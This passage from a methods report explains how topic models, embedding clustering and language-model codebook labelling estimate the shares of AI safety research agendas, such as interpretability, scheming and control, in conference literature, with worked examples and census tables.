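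This also affects the yearly shares. A topic with 5% of the words in an average abstract would be estimated at 3.5%, and very small topics would look larger than they are. Using a smaller α or counting the assigned words directly reduces the distortion, but neither adds information that the abstract lacks. *Experimental Design Signatures Emerge from Topic Modeling of Graphene Oxide Literature* makes this point about materials science, where titles and abstracts often leave out the technical details that separate related applications. Similarly, an alignment abstract about detecting dishonest answers may not mention whether the researchers looked inside the model or only at its output.

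The problem is worse for years with few papers. *From systems to biology*, which applied a topic model to 8,809 abstracts, starts in 2003 because each earlier year had only a few papers. Many alignment agendas also had only a few papers a year until recently.

A topic model can also merge a small agenda into a larger topic. The analyst chooses the number of topics, and using one of them for only a few papers improves the model's fit little. In a 50-topic model of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, the average topic would hold about 44 papers' worth of words. The 14 papers on scheming and deception would probably share a topic with red-teaming or interpretability, so growth in deception research would look like growth in that larger topic.

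Increasing the number of topics helps, but it also splits the large agendas. Griffiths and Steyvers tried eight values from 50 to 1,000 and chose 300 because it accounted best for the words. That is a sensible statistical test, but the resulting number may not be the best one for separating agendas. Arabov (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research*, set LDA to ten topics based on a rough expectation of how many major research areas there were. Clustering embeddings doesn't avoid the problem. Arabov's other model began with 115 clusters and merged them into 19 topics, and one of those topics ("text, speech, translation, recognition") held 41% of the papers.

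Many topics match no research agenda. Hall and colleagues judged only 36 of their first 100 topics relevant, and even their final list includes a topic of French function words such as "le" and "des", presumably from papers written in French. One of Griffiths and Steyvers's topics consisted of general scientific vocabulary. In *A Computational Approach to Qualitative Analysis in Large Textual Datasets*, 33 of 45 topics had an identifiable subject.

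A topic's share depends on whether these leftover topics are counted. Suppose an interpretability topic has an average weight of 4% and topics of stock phrases take up 40%. Interpretability then has 4% of all the words but 6.7% of the words in meaningful topics (4 ÷ 60). Either figure could appear in a chart as "the share of interpretability".

Other topics are meaningful but have the wrong boundaries, because they form around vocabulary, not aims. Odden, Tyseng and colleagues (2024), in *Using Text Embeddings for Deductive Qualitative Research at Scale in Physics Education*, describe an earlier LDA model of 18 years of conference papers. One of its ten topics was about students' difficulties with quantum mechanics, probably because those papers have distinctive vocabulary. The researchers would have preferred a topic on conceptual difficulties across all of physics. A topic model is likely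 to have the same problem with scalable oversight, because a paper on debate between models and a paper on breaking tasks into parts share an aim but may have few specialist words in common.

The model produces lists of words, and a person has to name them. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 news articles and named one of them "Education". Its top fifteen words include "school", "students" and "teachers", but also "Haiti" and the surnames of two Haitian presidents, Manigat and Namphy. Anyone who charted this topic as education coverage would also count some coverage of Haitian politics. A topic usually gives noticeable weight to hundreds of words, but published tables tend to show only ten or fifteen. Before calling a topic "interpretability", an analyst should read a sample of the documents that contribute to it, including some with middling weights, since those with the highest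 weights nearly always fit the name.

### Giving the model keywords

Seeded topic models let the analyst say in advance what some of the topics should be about. After their first run, Hall and colleagues picked seed words by hand for ten subjects that the model had missed, such as word-sense disambiguation. They combined these with the 36 topics they had kept and used all 46 as the starting point for a new run with 100 topics.

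In LDA, an analyst can seed a topic by changing the constant β. Griffiths and Steyvers set it to 0.1 for every word, which in effect adds a tenth of an occurrence to each word's count in each topic. An analyst could instead set it to 50 for "scheming" and "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance on a test) in one topic. The sampler would then tend to assign those words to that topic and, as a result, other words from the same abstracts too.

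Keyword-assisted topic models let the analyst specify topics with keywords. Each of these topics has two word distributions, one limited to its keywords and one covering the whole vocabulary, and the model estimates how much the topic draws on each. The analyst usually leaves some topics without keywords to cover the remaining content.

Seeding makes it more likely that a small agenda gets its own topic, and it fixes the topic's intended meaning before anyone sees the trend. But how well it works depends on the keywords. In Hall and colleagues' corpus, "alignment" is one of the top three words in the topic on statistical machine translation, where it means matching words between two languages. Using the word as a seed for AI alignment would pull in translation papers.

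A seeded topic can also include papers from outside its agenda. If 14 papers on scheming share most of their other vocabulary with 200 papers on red-teaming, the topic may include much of the red-teaming work too, so the analyst still has to read the papers assigned to it. A list of keywords cannot express a rule for borderline cases, such as the one in Silva's codebook that divides interpretability papers between safety and ethics. Papers in both groups may use "explanation", "feature" and "model" throughout, and a topic model may fail to separate them because it uses only word counts.

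## How do embeddings and clustering measure a share?

Embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, can pick up similarities that word counts miss because they process words in context. MiniLM, a small general-purpose model, produces 384 numbers for each text, and SPECTER, a model for scientific papers, produces 768. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, but the distance between two texts' lists indicates how similar the texts are. Two abstracts about detecting when a model lies should be close together even if one uses "deception" and the other "dishonesty".

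This closeness comes from training. Developers give the model pairs of related texts and adjust it until related texts have more similar embeddings than unrelated ones. For SPECTER, the related texts are papers that cite each other. General-purpose models learn from many kinds of pairs, such as questions and their answers.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

*cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

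Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a* as an arrow from zero. Suppose three papers have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The similarity of the first two is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The similarity of the first and third is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

A paper's embedding depends on how much of its text the model receives, and models limit their input to a set number of tokens (words or parts of words). Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, embedded the titles and abstracts of 500,000 papers and found that MiniLM's standard limit of 256 tokens cut off text in about half of them. In a sample of 52,000 papers, leaving out the abstract changed an average of 71% of each paper's 25 nearest neighbours, while leaving out the title changed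 22%. Papers whose records lack abstracts could therefore be misplaced.

### From embeddings to clusters

BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022) is a common way to turn embeddings into topics. It embeds the documents, reduces the number of dimensions, finds clusters, and lists the words that distinguish each cluster.

Embeddings need to be reduced to fewer dimensions because distances become less informative in hundreds of dimensions, where a paper's nearest and farthest neighbours can be almost equally far away. The UMAP algorithm links each paper to its nearest neighbours and arranges the papers in a smaller space, keeping linked papers close together. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, used 15 neighbours and reduced the embeddings from 384 dimensions to five.

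HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, looks for dense regions in this smaller space. It uses an adjusted distance between two papers *a* and *b*:

*adjusted distance = the largest of: the distance from a to b, the distance from a to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the distance from b to its k-th nearest neighbour*

The clustering algorithm adjusts the distances between papers so that those in sparse regions are further from everything else. It links the papers into a tree using the shortest adjusted distances, then removes the links, starting with the longest. The tree breaks into groups, and the algorithm keeps those that hold together over a wide range of distances. Papers that break off without joining a lasting group remain unassigned.

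The analyst sets a minimum cluster size, not the number of clusters. Arabov used a minimum of 10 papers, and the Reddit study used 541 texts. An agenda with fewer papers than the minimum cannot have its own cluster. Silva's 14 papers on scheming and deception could form one with a minimum of 10, but not with a minimum of 20.

To describe the clusters, BERTopic joins all the documents in each cluster into one long text and scores its words:

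*score of word t in cluster c = (uses of t in c) × log(1 + A ÷ uses of t in all clusters)*

Suppose *A*, the average number of words per cluster, is 10,000. If "circuit" occurs 200 times in a cluster and 250 times overall, its score is 200 × log(41), or about 743. If "model" occurs 400 times in the cluster but 20,000 times overall, its score is 400 × log(1.5), or about 162. "Circuit" therefore ranks higher, even though the cluster contains "model" twice as often. These scores only help people name the cluster and don't affect which papers are in it.

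An analyst with too many clusters can have BERTopic repeatedly merge the smallest cluster with the one most similar to it. This makes a chart easier to read, but it first removes the smallest agendas, which are often the ones a funder wants to find.

The share for a year is the number of that year's papers in the cluster divided by the total number of papers from that year. BERTopic puts each paper in at most one cluster, so, like any single-label count, it can't count a paper on two agendas toward both. To track trends, it clusters papers from all years together, then recalculates each cluster's typical words for each period. Grootendorst gives the example of a topic on cars, which might feature "Tesla" in 2020 but not in 1990. Interpretability papers from 2018 and 2026 can fall in the same cluster despite using different terms, if their embeddings are close enough.

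Grootendorst tested BERTopic on news articles, tweets and speeches, measuring whether a topic's top words tend to occur together and whether different topics have different words. On BBC news articles, BERTopic scored 0.167 on the first measure, compared with 0.014 for LDA. This makes its topics easier to understand, but these scores don't show that a cluster's share is accurate, because a cluster can have an excellent list of words and still miss half the papers on an agenda.

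### Papers without a cluster

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 papers. HDBSCAN puts 70 in an interpretability cluster and 630 in other clusters, and leaves 300 unassigned. Interpretability's share is 7% of all papers (70 ÷ 1,000) or 10% of assigned papers (70 ÷ 700).

Reporting 7% means assuming that none of the unassigned papers are about interpretability, while reporting 10% means assuming that it is as common among them as among the assigned papers. The clusters alone can't show whether either assumption is true. If all 300 unassigned papers were about interpretability, the share would be 37%. Reading a random 50 of them would narrow the range a lot. If five were about interpretability, the best guess would be 30 in the whole group, and the estimated share would be (70 + 30) ÷ 1,000 = 10%. If only one was, the estimate would be 7.6%.

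The unassigned group can also create a false trend. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are about interpretability in each of two years, but the unassigned fraction falls from 30% to 15% for every subject. The interpretability cluster then grows from 70 papers to 85, and its share of all papers rises from 7% to 8.5%, while its share of assigned papers stays at 10%. Here the share of assigned papers is the better measure, but only because the unassigned fraction was the same for every subject. If an agenda's papers have an unusual mix of subjects, a larger fraction of them may be unassigned.

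Clustering often leaves a large share of texts unassigned. Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, applied BERTopic to posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The first run produced one huge topic with 2,752 pieces of text, so Wieczorek clustered those again. The second run found 42 topics and left 867 pieces (32%) unassigned. The huge first topic may partly reflect the choice of embedding model, SciBERT, which was not trained to compare whole documents.

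BERTopic can move every unassigned paper to its closest cluster. This removes the ambiguity from the chart but adds papers that the algorithm had left out as a poor fit, so it makes sense to read a sample of them too.

An analyst can narrow the text before clustering it, so that clusters are less likely to form around a method or a type of data. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) used a classifier to pick out sentences about society from AI papers and ran BERTopic only on those sentences.

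Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used BERTopic only to explore their 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 came from ethics conferences and 1,780 from the safety literature. They also mapped which terms occurred together, compared word frequencies in the two groups, and calculated the average cosine similarity between safety and ethics papers for each year. That average can show whether the two groups are becoming more similar, but it doesn't measure any agenda's share of the literature.

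The researchers wrote their own list of risk types, which ended up with 56 for safety and 60 for ethics, and one of them assigned the papers to these types. Sorting by hand could separate papers that clustering might merge, such as ethics papers on explaining automated decisions and safety papers on the mechanisms inside models.

### Starting from a fixed agenda

If the agenda is known in advance, an analyst can choose some papers that clearly belong to it, average their embeddings, and measure how close every other document is to that average, called a centroid. This method doesn't require a cluster that matches the agenda.

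Odden and colleagues tested this on 1,745 physics-education papers, using their earlier LDA model as the comparison. For each of its ten topics they took the 15 papers with the highest LDA scores and averaged their embeddings. They then calculated the cosine distance *x* (1 minus the similarity) from every paper to every centroid. The similarities typically fell between 0.91 and 0.96, so they stretched the small differences with an exponential formula:

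*score for topic k = e^(−αxₖ) ÷ the sum of e^(−αx) over all topics*

The constant α controls how strongly a paper's score concentrates on its closest topic. Suppose there are only two topics, and a paper has a similarity of 0.96 to one and 0.94 to the other. With the same embeddings, the paper's scores are 60% and 40% when α = 20, 87% and 13% when α = 94, and 98% and 2% when α = 200.

Odden and colleagues tried about 500 combinations of settings and chose the one that came closest to the LDA scores, with α = 94. The differences between each paper's embedding and LDA scores, added up across all papers, came to 1,061 out of a possible 3,490, so the embeddings recovered about 70% of the LDA scores. The trends over time also looked similar, including a large rise in research on community and identity.

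The 70% measures agreement between two methods, and the comparison favoured agreement because LDA supplied the example papers and the researchers tuned α to match LDA. But some of the disagreement probably counts in favour of the embeddings. Of the five papers on which the methods differed most, LDA put four mainly under difficulties with quantum mechanics, although most were about vectors. The embeddings put all four mainly under representations, which seems a better fit for papers on vectors.

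In a second analysis, the researchers defined eight topics themselves, mostly from a published review of the field, and chose four example papers for each subtopic. To see how much the examples mattered, they recalculated the centroids 1,000 times, each time using three of the four. They used the spread of the results as error bars for the yearly trends. The error bars reflect the choice among the selected examples, but not the chance that another researcher would define a topic differently.

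The scores for each paper always add up to 100%, even if the paper fits none of the topics. One paper on thermodynamics in chemistry and engineering received 10–15% for each of four topics. Most documents in a corpus of all machine-learning papers are unrelated to alignment, so this scoring would give alignment agendas a share of papers on weather forecasting. To measure one agenda in such a corpus, it is better to count only documents whose similarity to the centroid is above a threshold.

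The threshold then largely determines the share. Here is an invented corpus of 1,000 papers, of which 50 (5%) are really on the agenda:

| Minimum similarity | Papers counted | Of these, really on the agenda | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 2% |
| 0.93 | 60 | 42 | 6% |
| 0.91 | 180 | 49 | 18% |

Lowering the threshold by 0.04 multiplies the share by nine. At 0.93 the share is close to the true value, but partly by luck, because the 18 papers wrongly counted more than offset the 8 missed. An analyst should choose the threshold using hand-labelled papers, keep it fixed for every year, and correct the share for the remaining errors.

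A single centroid works badly for an agenda with several distinct parts. If some papers are about debate between models and others are about breaking tasks into smaller ones, the average of their embeddings may not be close to either group. Using a centroid for each part, or the similarity to the nearest example paper, avoids this problem.

A classifier makes use of papers that don't belong to the agenda as well as papers that do. The simplest common choice is logistic regression, which gives every number in the embedding a weight:

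*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))*

The x values are the numbers in the embedding. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that papers on the agenda score close to 1 and the others close to 0. Unlike cosine similarity, the classifier can therefore ignore differences that don't matter for the agenda, but it still needs a threshold.

A classifier separates two groups of papers more easily when the groups are less alike. In *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature* (2025), a logistic classifier told whole academic fields apart almost perfectly. Separating interpretability from other work on language models is much harder, so the training examples should include papers that are close to interpretability but fall outside it.

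### The 2022 map of alignment research

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, applied clustering and a classifier to the first version of the Alignment Research Dataset. Their main analysis covered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, leaving out the blogs, newsletters, transcripts and other material they had also collected. Yearly output from these two sources grew from fewer than 20 documents in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022.

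They embedded each document with SPECTER, using the title and abstract for papers and the title and first two to five paragraphs for most posts. They used UMAP to draw a two-dimensional map and k-means to group the embeddings. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Unlike HDBSCAN, it assigns every document to a group.

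The researchers chose five clusters after checking how much each extra cluster reduced the distances between documents and their centres. They named the clusters by looking at the most prolific authors in each and then checked the names against the most frequent words.

| Cluster | Subject | Documents | Share | Main outlet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% | arXiv |
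| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 31% | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | arXiv |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 12% | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | 21% | Alignment Forum |

The shares here use the total of the published cluster sizes, 3,201, as the denominator. That total is 356 more than the number of documents in the two sources, so the shares are approximate.

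Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. Some of this separation could come from writing style, since SPECTER was trained on scientific papers and forum posts often read differently. But given the clusters' subjects, most of the difference is plausibly real. Because of this separation, the shares depend heavily on the mix of sources. Three quarters of the documents were forum posts, so foundations, the largest cluster, would have a much smaller share in a corpus of only arXiv papers.

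None of the five clusters corresponds to interpretability or scalable oversight, so the map can't measure either one's share. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that the number of clusters was partly subjective, and that similar texts don't necessarily share a method or a research agenda.

The team developed the classifier when trying to explain why the number of arXiv papers seemed to drop sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that their arXiv collection was missing recent papers, because it was based on a 2020 bibliography that they had extended by hand.

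The researchers trained a logistic classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 papers outside the collection that the alignment papers cited. They trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest. It reached an AUC of 0.75, which means it would score a random alignment paper above a random cited paper about 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The test was fairly demanding because the cited papers were often on closely related subjects. The classifier also reliably rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, which was much easier, and accepted Alignment Forum posts.

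The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and counted those scoring above 75% as alignment research. They chose this threshold by looking at the scores of forum posts and at individual papers. It is unrelated to the AUC, which has the same value. This added 4,621 papers, and with these included, the number of arXiv papers rose about as fast as the number of forum posts. The team concluded that the decline had come from a gap in their collection. When they redrew the map with the new papers, the original clusters stayed in distinct regions.

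The conclusion about the gap is convincing because the bibliography dated from exactly when the decline began. The size of the recovered growth is less certain because the paper gives no error rate for the 4,621 additions, which outnumber the original papers by more than six to one. If the classifier wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated papers, it would add 500 false matches for every 10,000 unrelated papers it screened. arXiv's AI section was also growing quickly, so false additions would have increased even if alignment research hadn't grown.

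### Which embedding models separate topics best?

Kirchner and colleagues chose SPECTER because it was made for scientific papers. More recent tests suggest that general-purpose models now work better.

In the most relevant study, *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) used citations to group 3.58 million papers, putting papers together if they cited each other, shared references, or often appeared together in other papers' references. This produced about 73,000 sub-fields and, within them, about 329,000 narrower groups that Yoo calls research agendas. Yoo then used four embedding models to find the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1.6 million papers, and checked how many were in the same group as the paper.

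| Model | Same sub-field, eight sciences | Same agenda, eight sciences | Same agenda, computer science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Embedding | 52.4% | 21.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.9% | 21.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.3% | 17.8% | 25.0% |
| SPECTER2 | 44.7% | 15.2% | 23.4% |

SPECTER2 was the weakest overall, even though it was trained using citations. In one of Yoo's examples, all ten neighbours of a paper were about the same type of young star, but nine belonged to different research programmes, such as X-ray observations. The embeddings matched agendas better when the paper used distinctive technical terms.

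The agenda figures probably understate how well embeddings would work for an alignment agenda. Yoo's agendas average 19 papers, excluding groups of one, and fewer than half of all the papers were in the search. An agenda of average size therefore had fewer than ten other papers to find, so even a perfect model couldn't have filled all ten places correctly. Looking only at the nearest paper largely avoids this problem, but that paper still came from a different agenda more than half the time. Interpretability, with hundreds of conference papers, is much broader than Yoo's agendas, so its results would probably fall between the sub-field and agenda figures. Results for small lines of work, such as research on scheming, would be closer to the agenda figures.

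Yoo also tried using citations to find papers on 80 chosen agendas. Ordinary word search, with the results reordered by citations, put a paper from the right agenda first 59.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the best embedding model. In computer science, however, it did so only 42.0% of the time, compared with 51.7% for Qwen3-8B. The computer science result is weak evidence because there were only ten agendas per science, but it gives little reason to expect citations to help with alignment papers.

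Tests within machine learning show smaller differences between models. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) used the abstracts of 24,445 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024. They sorted about half of the papers into 45 classes using the papers' keywords, then predicted each paper's class from its ten nearest neighbours. OpenAI's embedding model got 62.3% right, SPECTER2 got 58.8%, and TF-IDF, which uses only word counts, got 59.2%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about one percentage point. Some mistakes may be harmless, because "interpretability" and "explainability" were separate classes.

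Larger models don't always produce better clusters. *SemCSE* (2025) introduced a model for scientific abstracts that scored 0.739 on a clustering test. NvEmbed, which has 7.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.721, while the much smaller MiniLM scored 0.730. Models with similar scores can also give the same paper different neighbours. In Treny Ortega's comparison, two models had on average only about eight of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours in common.

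Standard benchmarks are of limited use for choosing an embedding model for this purpose. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists clustering tests based on arXiv and two medical and biological repositories, which check whether papers group by subfield. A model could do well on these tests and still fail to separate papers on control from papers on scalable oversight. It would be more informative to label a few hundred alignment papers by hand and check how often each model places papers from the same agenda next to each other.

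## How do language models label papers against a fixed definition?

Unlike word counts and embedding distances, a language model can directly apply a written rule about a paper's purpose. Silva chose a language model over keyword matching because words such as "alignment" and "bias" have several meanings. "Alignment" can refer to matching up two images, and "bias" can be statistical or social.

Without a codebook, a model tends to produce too many categories. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose two or three topic labels for each of 13,388 popular arXiv papers, which produced 6,673 different labels. A later step merges each month's labels into about 20 groups, for example combining "Multimodal LLMs" with "Vision-Language Models". But the overall ranking still lists these two separately, with 10.0% and 11.9% of papers. Vision-language research could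 therefore make up anywhere from about 12% to nearly 22% of the papers, depending on how many are in both groups.

A codebook can also keep very small agendas separate. Silva's has a category for control, which contains only two papers.

Papers on an agenda missing from the list of categories will be scattered among the nearest ones or end up under general machine learning. The results also depend on how the categories are defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, uses a broad definition. Its *How we define AI safety* covers any research on making AI systems work as intended, with few side effects, in real-world conditions. That includes much of the reliability research that Silva puts in a separate class. ETO also counts review papers, while Roytburg and Miller's prompt excludes surveys and datasets that make no new contribution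 to safety or ethics.

### Writing the codebook

Silva's codebook has four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. Each paper goes into one class, according to its main focus. The safety class has 19 subdomains, adapted from published research agendas. The 2026 census of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers uses four very similar classes and 17 safety subdomains.

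Class definitions leave many papers undecided, so the codebook needs rules for borderline cases. Besides the rule on interpretability, Silva has these:

- Attacks that extract training data from a language model count as safety, while methods for training on private data without exposing it count as ethics.
- Research on inputs designed to cause mistakes counts as safety for language models and agents, but as reliability for narrow image models.
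- Social bias in language models counts as ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.

The rule on designed inputs can make safety research appear to grow. If a team switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models, its new papers count as safety rather than reliability, even if its methods barely change. This makes sense for measuring how much research concerns highly capable systems, but it would exaggerate growth in the study of attacks.

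Examples in the prompt also help the model apply the definition. Roytburg and Miller's prompt gives a method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content as an example of safety work, and excludes work on protecting a system from ordinary cyberattacks.

### A generous screen and a strict second look

Most machine-learning papers have nothing to do with safety, so running a long prompt on every one wastes money. Silva screened all 69,290 papers with a short prompt, then used a prompt of about 4,100 words on those that passed.

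In the screen, the model received up to 2,000 characters of each paper's title and abstract and returned a class, a confidence level and a short justification. It had to keep uncertain safety or ethics papers in those classes with low confidence. The screen kept 8,374 papers (12.1%), including 3,172 in the safety class.

The detailed prompt included worked examples of difficult cases, such as unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model). The model scored each paper 1 if safety was a side note, 2 if it was a goal equal to others and 3 if it was the main goal. Silva dropped the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182 safety papers, or 68.8% of those screened in. The model also recorded each paper's main subdomain and an optional second one.

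The screen should be generous because the detailed prompt can remove a wrongly kept paper but never sees a wrongly dropped one. The rates multiply:

*overall sensitivity = sensitivity of the screen × sensitivity of the second stage*

*overall false-positive rate = false-positive rate of the screen × false-positive rate of the second stage*

The second-stage rates apply only to papers that pass the screen. Suppose 500 of 10,000 papers address an agenda, and the second stage keeps 95% of the on-agenda papers it receives and 10% of the others.

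| | Generous screen | Strict screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity of the screen | 96% | 80% |
| False-positive rate of the screen | 5% | 1% |
| Correct papers after both stages | 456 | 380 |
| Wrong papers after both stages | about 48 | about 10 |
| Papers on the agenda that are missed | 44 | 120 |

Even a perfect second stage could find no more than 400 of the 500 papers after the strict screen.

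Silva's second stage removes papers that barely concern safety, but it doesn't move papers between classes. Where the model's class differed from the screen's, the study recorded the new class but did not apply it. The second stage also misses safety papers that the screen put under reliability or general machine learning, because those papers never reached the detailed prompt.

The two-stage design cost about 81% less than giving every paper the detailed prompt. Since 12.1% of papers still received that prompt, screening a paper must have cost about 7% as much as coding it in detail.

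Roytburg and Miller first screened papers using 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which matched 11,831 papers. In a test, the keywords matched 68 of 75 known safety papers, but they also matched many unrelated ones. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then removed almost half of the 11,831 papers, including 65% of those from language-processing conferences but only 2% of those from ICLR. Without this step, safety and ethics research would have looked almost three times as common at the language-processing conferences, relative to ICLR, as it did in the final labels.

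### Keeping an audit trail

A reader who doubts a share should be able to trace it to individual papers. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for labelling with language models in software research, recommends reporting the provider, model version, settings and full prompts. It also makes sense to save the exact text the model received and its complete answer for every paper, including rejected ones, because any relevant papers the model missed will be among them.

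The census team has published its prompts, code and data, along with a searchable list that gives the model's reasoning for each safety paper. The reasoning helps readers find odd decisions, but it may not reflect how the model reached its label. Evidence copied from the abstract is easier to check than this reasoning. Silva's model had to copy the shortest phrase that showed how a paper dealt with race before judging it. An alignment study could require the model to copy a similar phrase for each agenda.

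### Safety's share of conference papers

The census used DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Silva used two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to classify main-track papers from ten conferences, including three on ethics and society. In the table, each share is the number of safety papers divided by the total number of papers in that study's corpus.

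| Year | Census: safety papers | Census: share | Silva: safety papers | Silva: share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

Both series show their largest relative increase between 2023 and 2024. The studies share many papers and use similar definitions and closely related models, so their close agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which probably changes the share little because the three conferences have similar proportions of safety papers.

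The census share grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but that figure depends heavily on the nine safety papers from 2019. With three more that year, the growth would have been about 19-fold, and measured from 2020 it is about 12-fold. The rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is based on many more papers.

### Which agendas the papers address

Here are the totals over all years, by each paper's main subdomain:

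| Subdomain | Census | Silva |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
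| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Model organisms (models given a flaw for study) | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
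| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| AI welfare | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | – | 91 (4.2%) |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | – | 13 (0.6%) |

Interpretability is the largest agenda in both counts, and control is nearly absent from both, although these totals cover only conference papers.

Interpretability and monitoring fell from more than half of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025. Over the same period, the combined share of work on attacking, testing or constraining models (robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling) rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

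Conferences published roughly as many agent foundations papers in 2025 as in 2020, although Silva describes the topic as having almost disappeared. Agent foundations made up 17.6% of 34 safety papers in 2020, or six papers, and 0.6% of 1,282 in 2025, or about eight. Its share fell because the rest of safety research grew.

Silva marks the shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers, which includes 2020. By the same standard, the census shares would be unstable for every year from 2019 to 2022. The two studies also disagree about which topic was largest in the early years. In the census, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva's rule on narrow image models may explain some of the difference, since it moves early robustness papers out of the safety class. The growth of work on attacking and constraining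 language models is well supported, but the claim that interpretability once dominated safety research is much less so.

### Combining labels with embeddings

Embeddings can be used to select which papers to give a language model. In Yoo's best result for computer science, about 28% of a paper's nearest neighbours shared its agenda, which is too low for assigning labels. But two random computer science papers shared an agenda only 0.028% of the time, so nearest neighbours were about a thousand times more likely to share one.

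An analyst can use embeddings to collect every paper within a generous distance of known examples, then have a language model label them. Labeling a random sample of the rest gives an estimate of how many papers this misses. Suppose the embeddings select 2,000 of 20,000 papers, and the model labels 300 of those as on the agenda. It then finds two more in a random sample of 500 from the remaining 18,000, which suggests about 72 missed papers. The estimated share rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%, though the increase is very rough because it is based on only two papers.

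Language models can help with keyword searches too. In one of Yoo's tests, a model wrote three to five searches for each agenda, and another model scored each search by the titles of its top ten results. For each agenda, Yoo kept the searches that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 and used the one that returned the most papers. To estimate an agenda's share of the literature, combining all the searches that passed would be safer, since each could find papers that the others miss.

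Clustering can find gaps in the codebook. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) clustered the embeddings of more than 100,000 conference papers into over 300 topics and had ChatGPT-5 name them. They preferred this to having a language model assign topics directly, which they considered unstable and slow at that scale. The census and Silva's study show that speed is less of an obstacle now, and a fixed list of categories probably makes the labels more stable.

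An analyst could apply Xue and colleagues' method to the papers that a codebook leaves under general machine learning. If one cluster contained alignment research, the analyst could add a category for it and relabel the papers from every year, because labelling only the new papers would make the agenda seem to start in the year the category was added.

*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how a language model can label a few thousand papers to train a classifier that costs less to run. CSET's earlier model for finding AI safety articles used weak supervision, which trains a classifier on labels from imperfect rules. *New features*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that for newer topics CSET selected potentially relevant articles, then ran a commercial language model over them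 with a chain of prompts. This worked about as well as the earlier methods on sets of articles labelled by experts.

### How much does the prompt matter?

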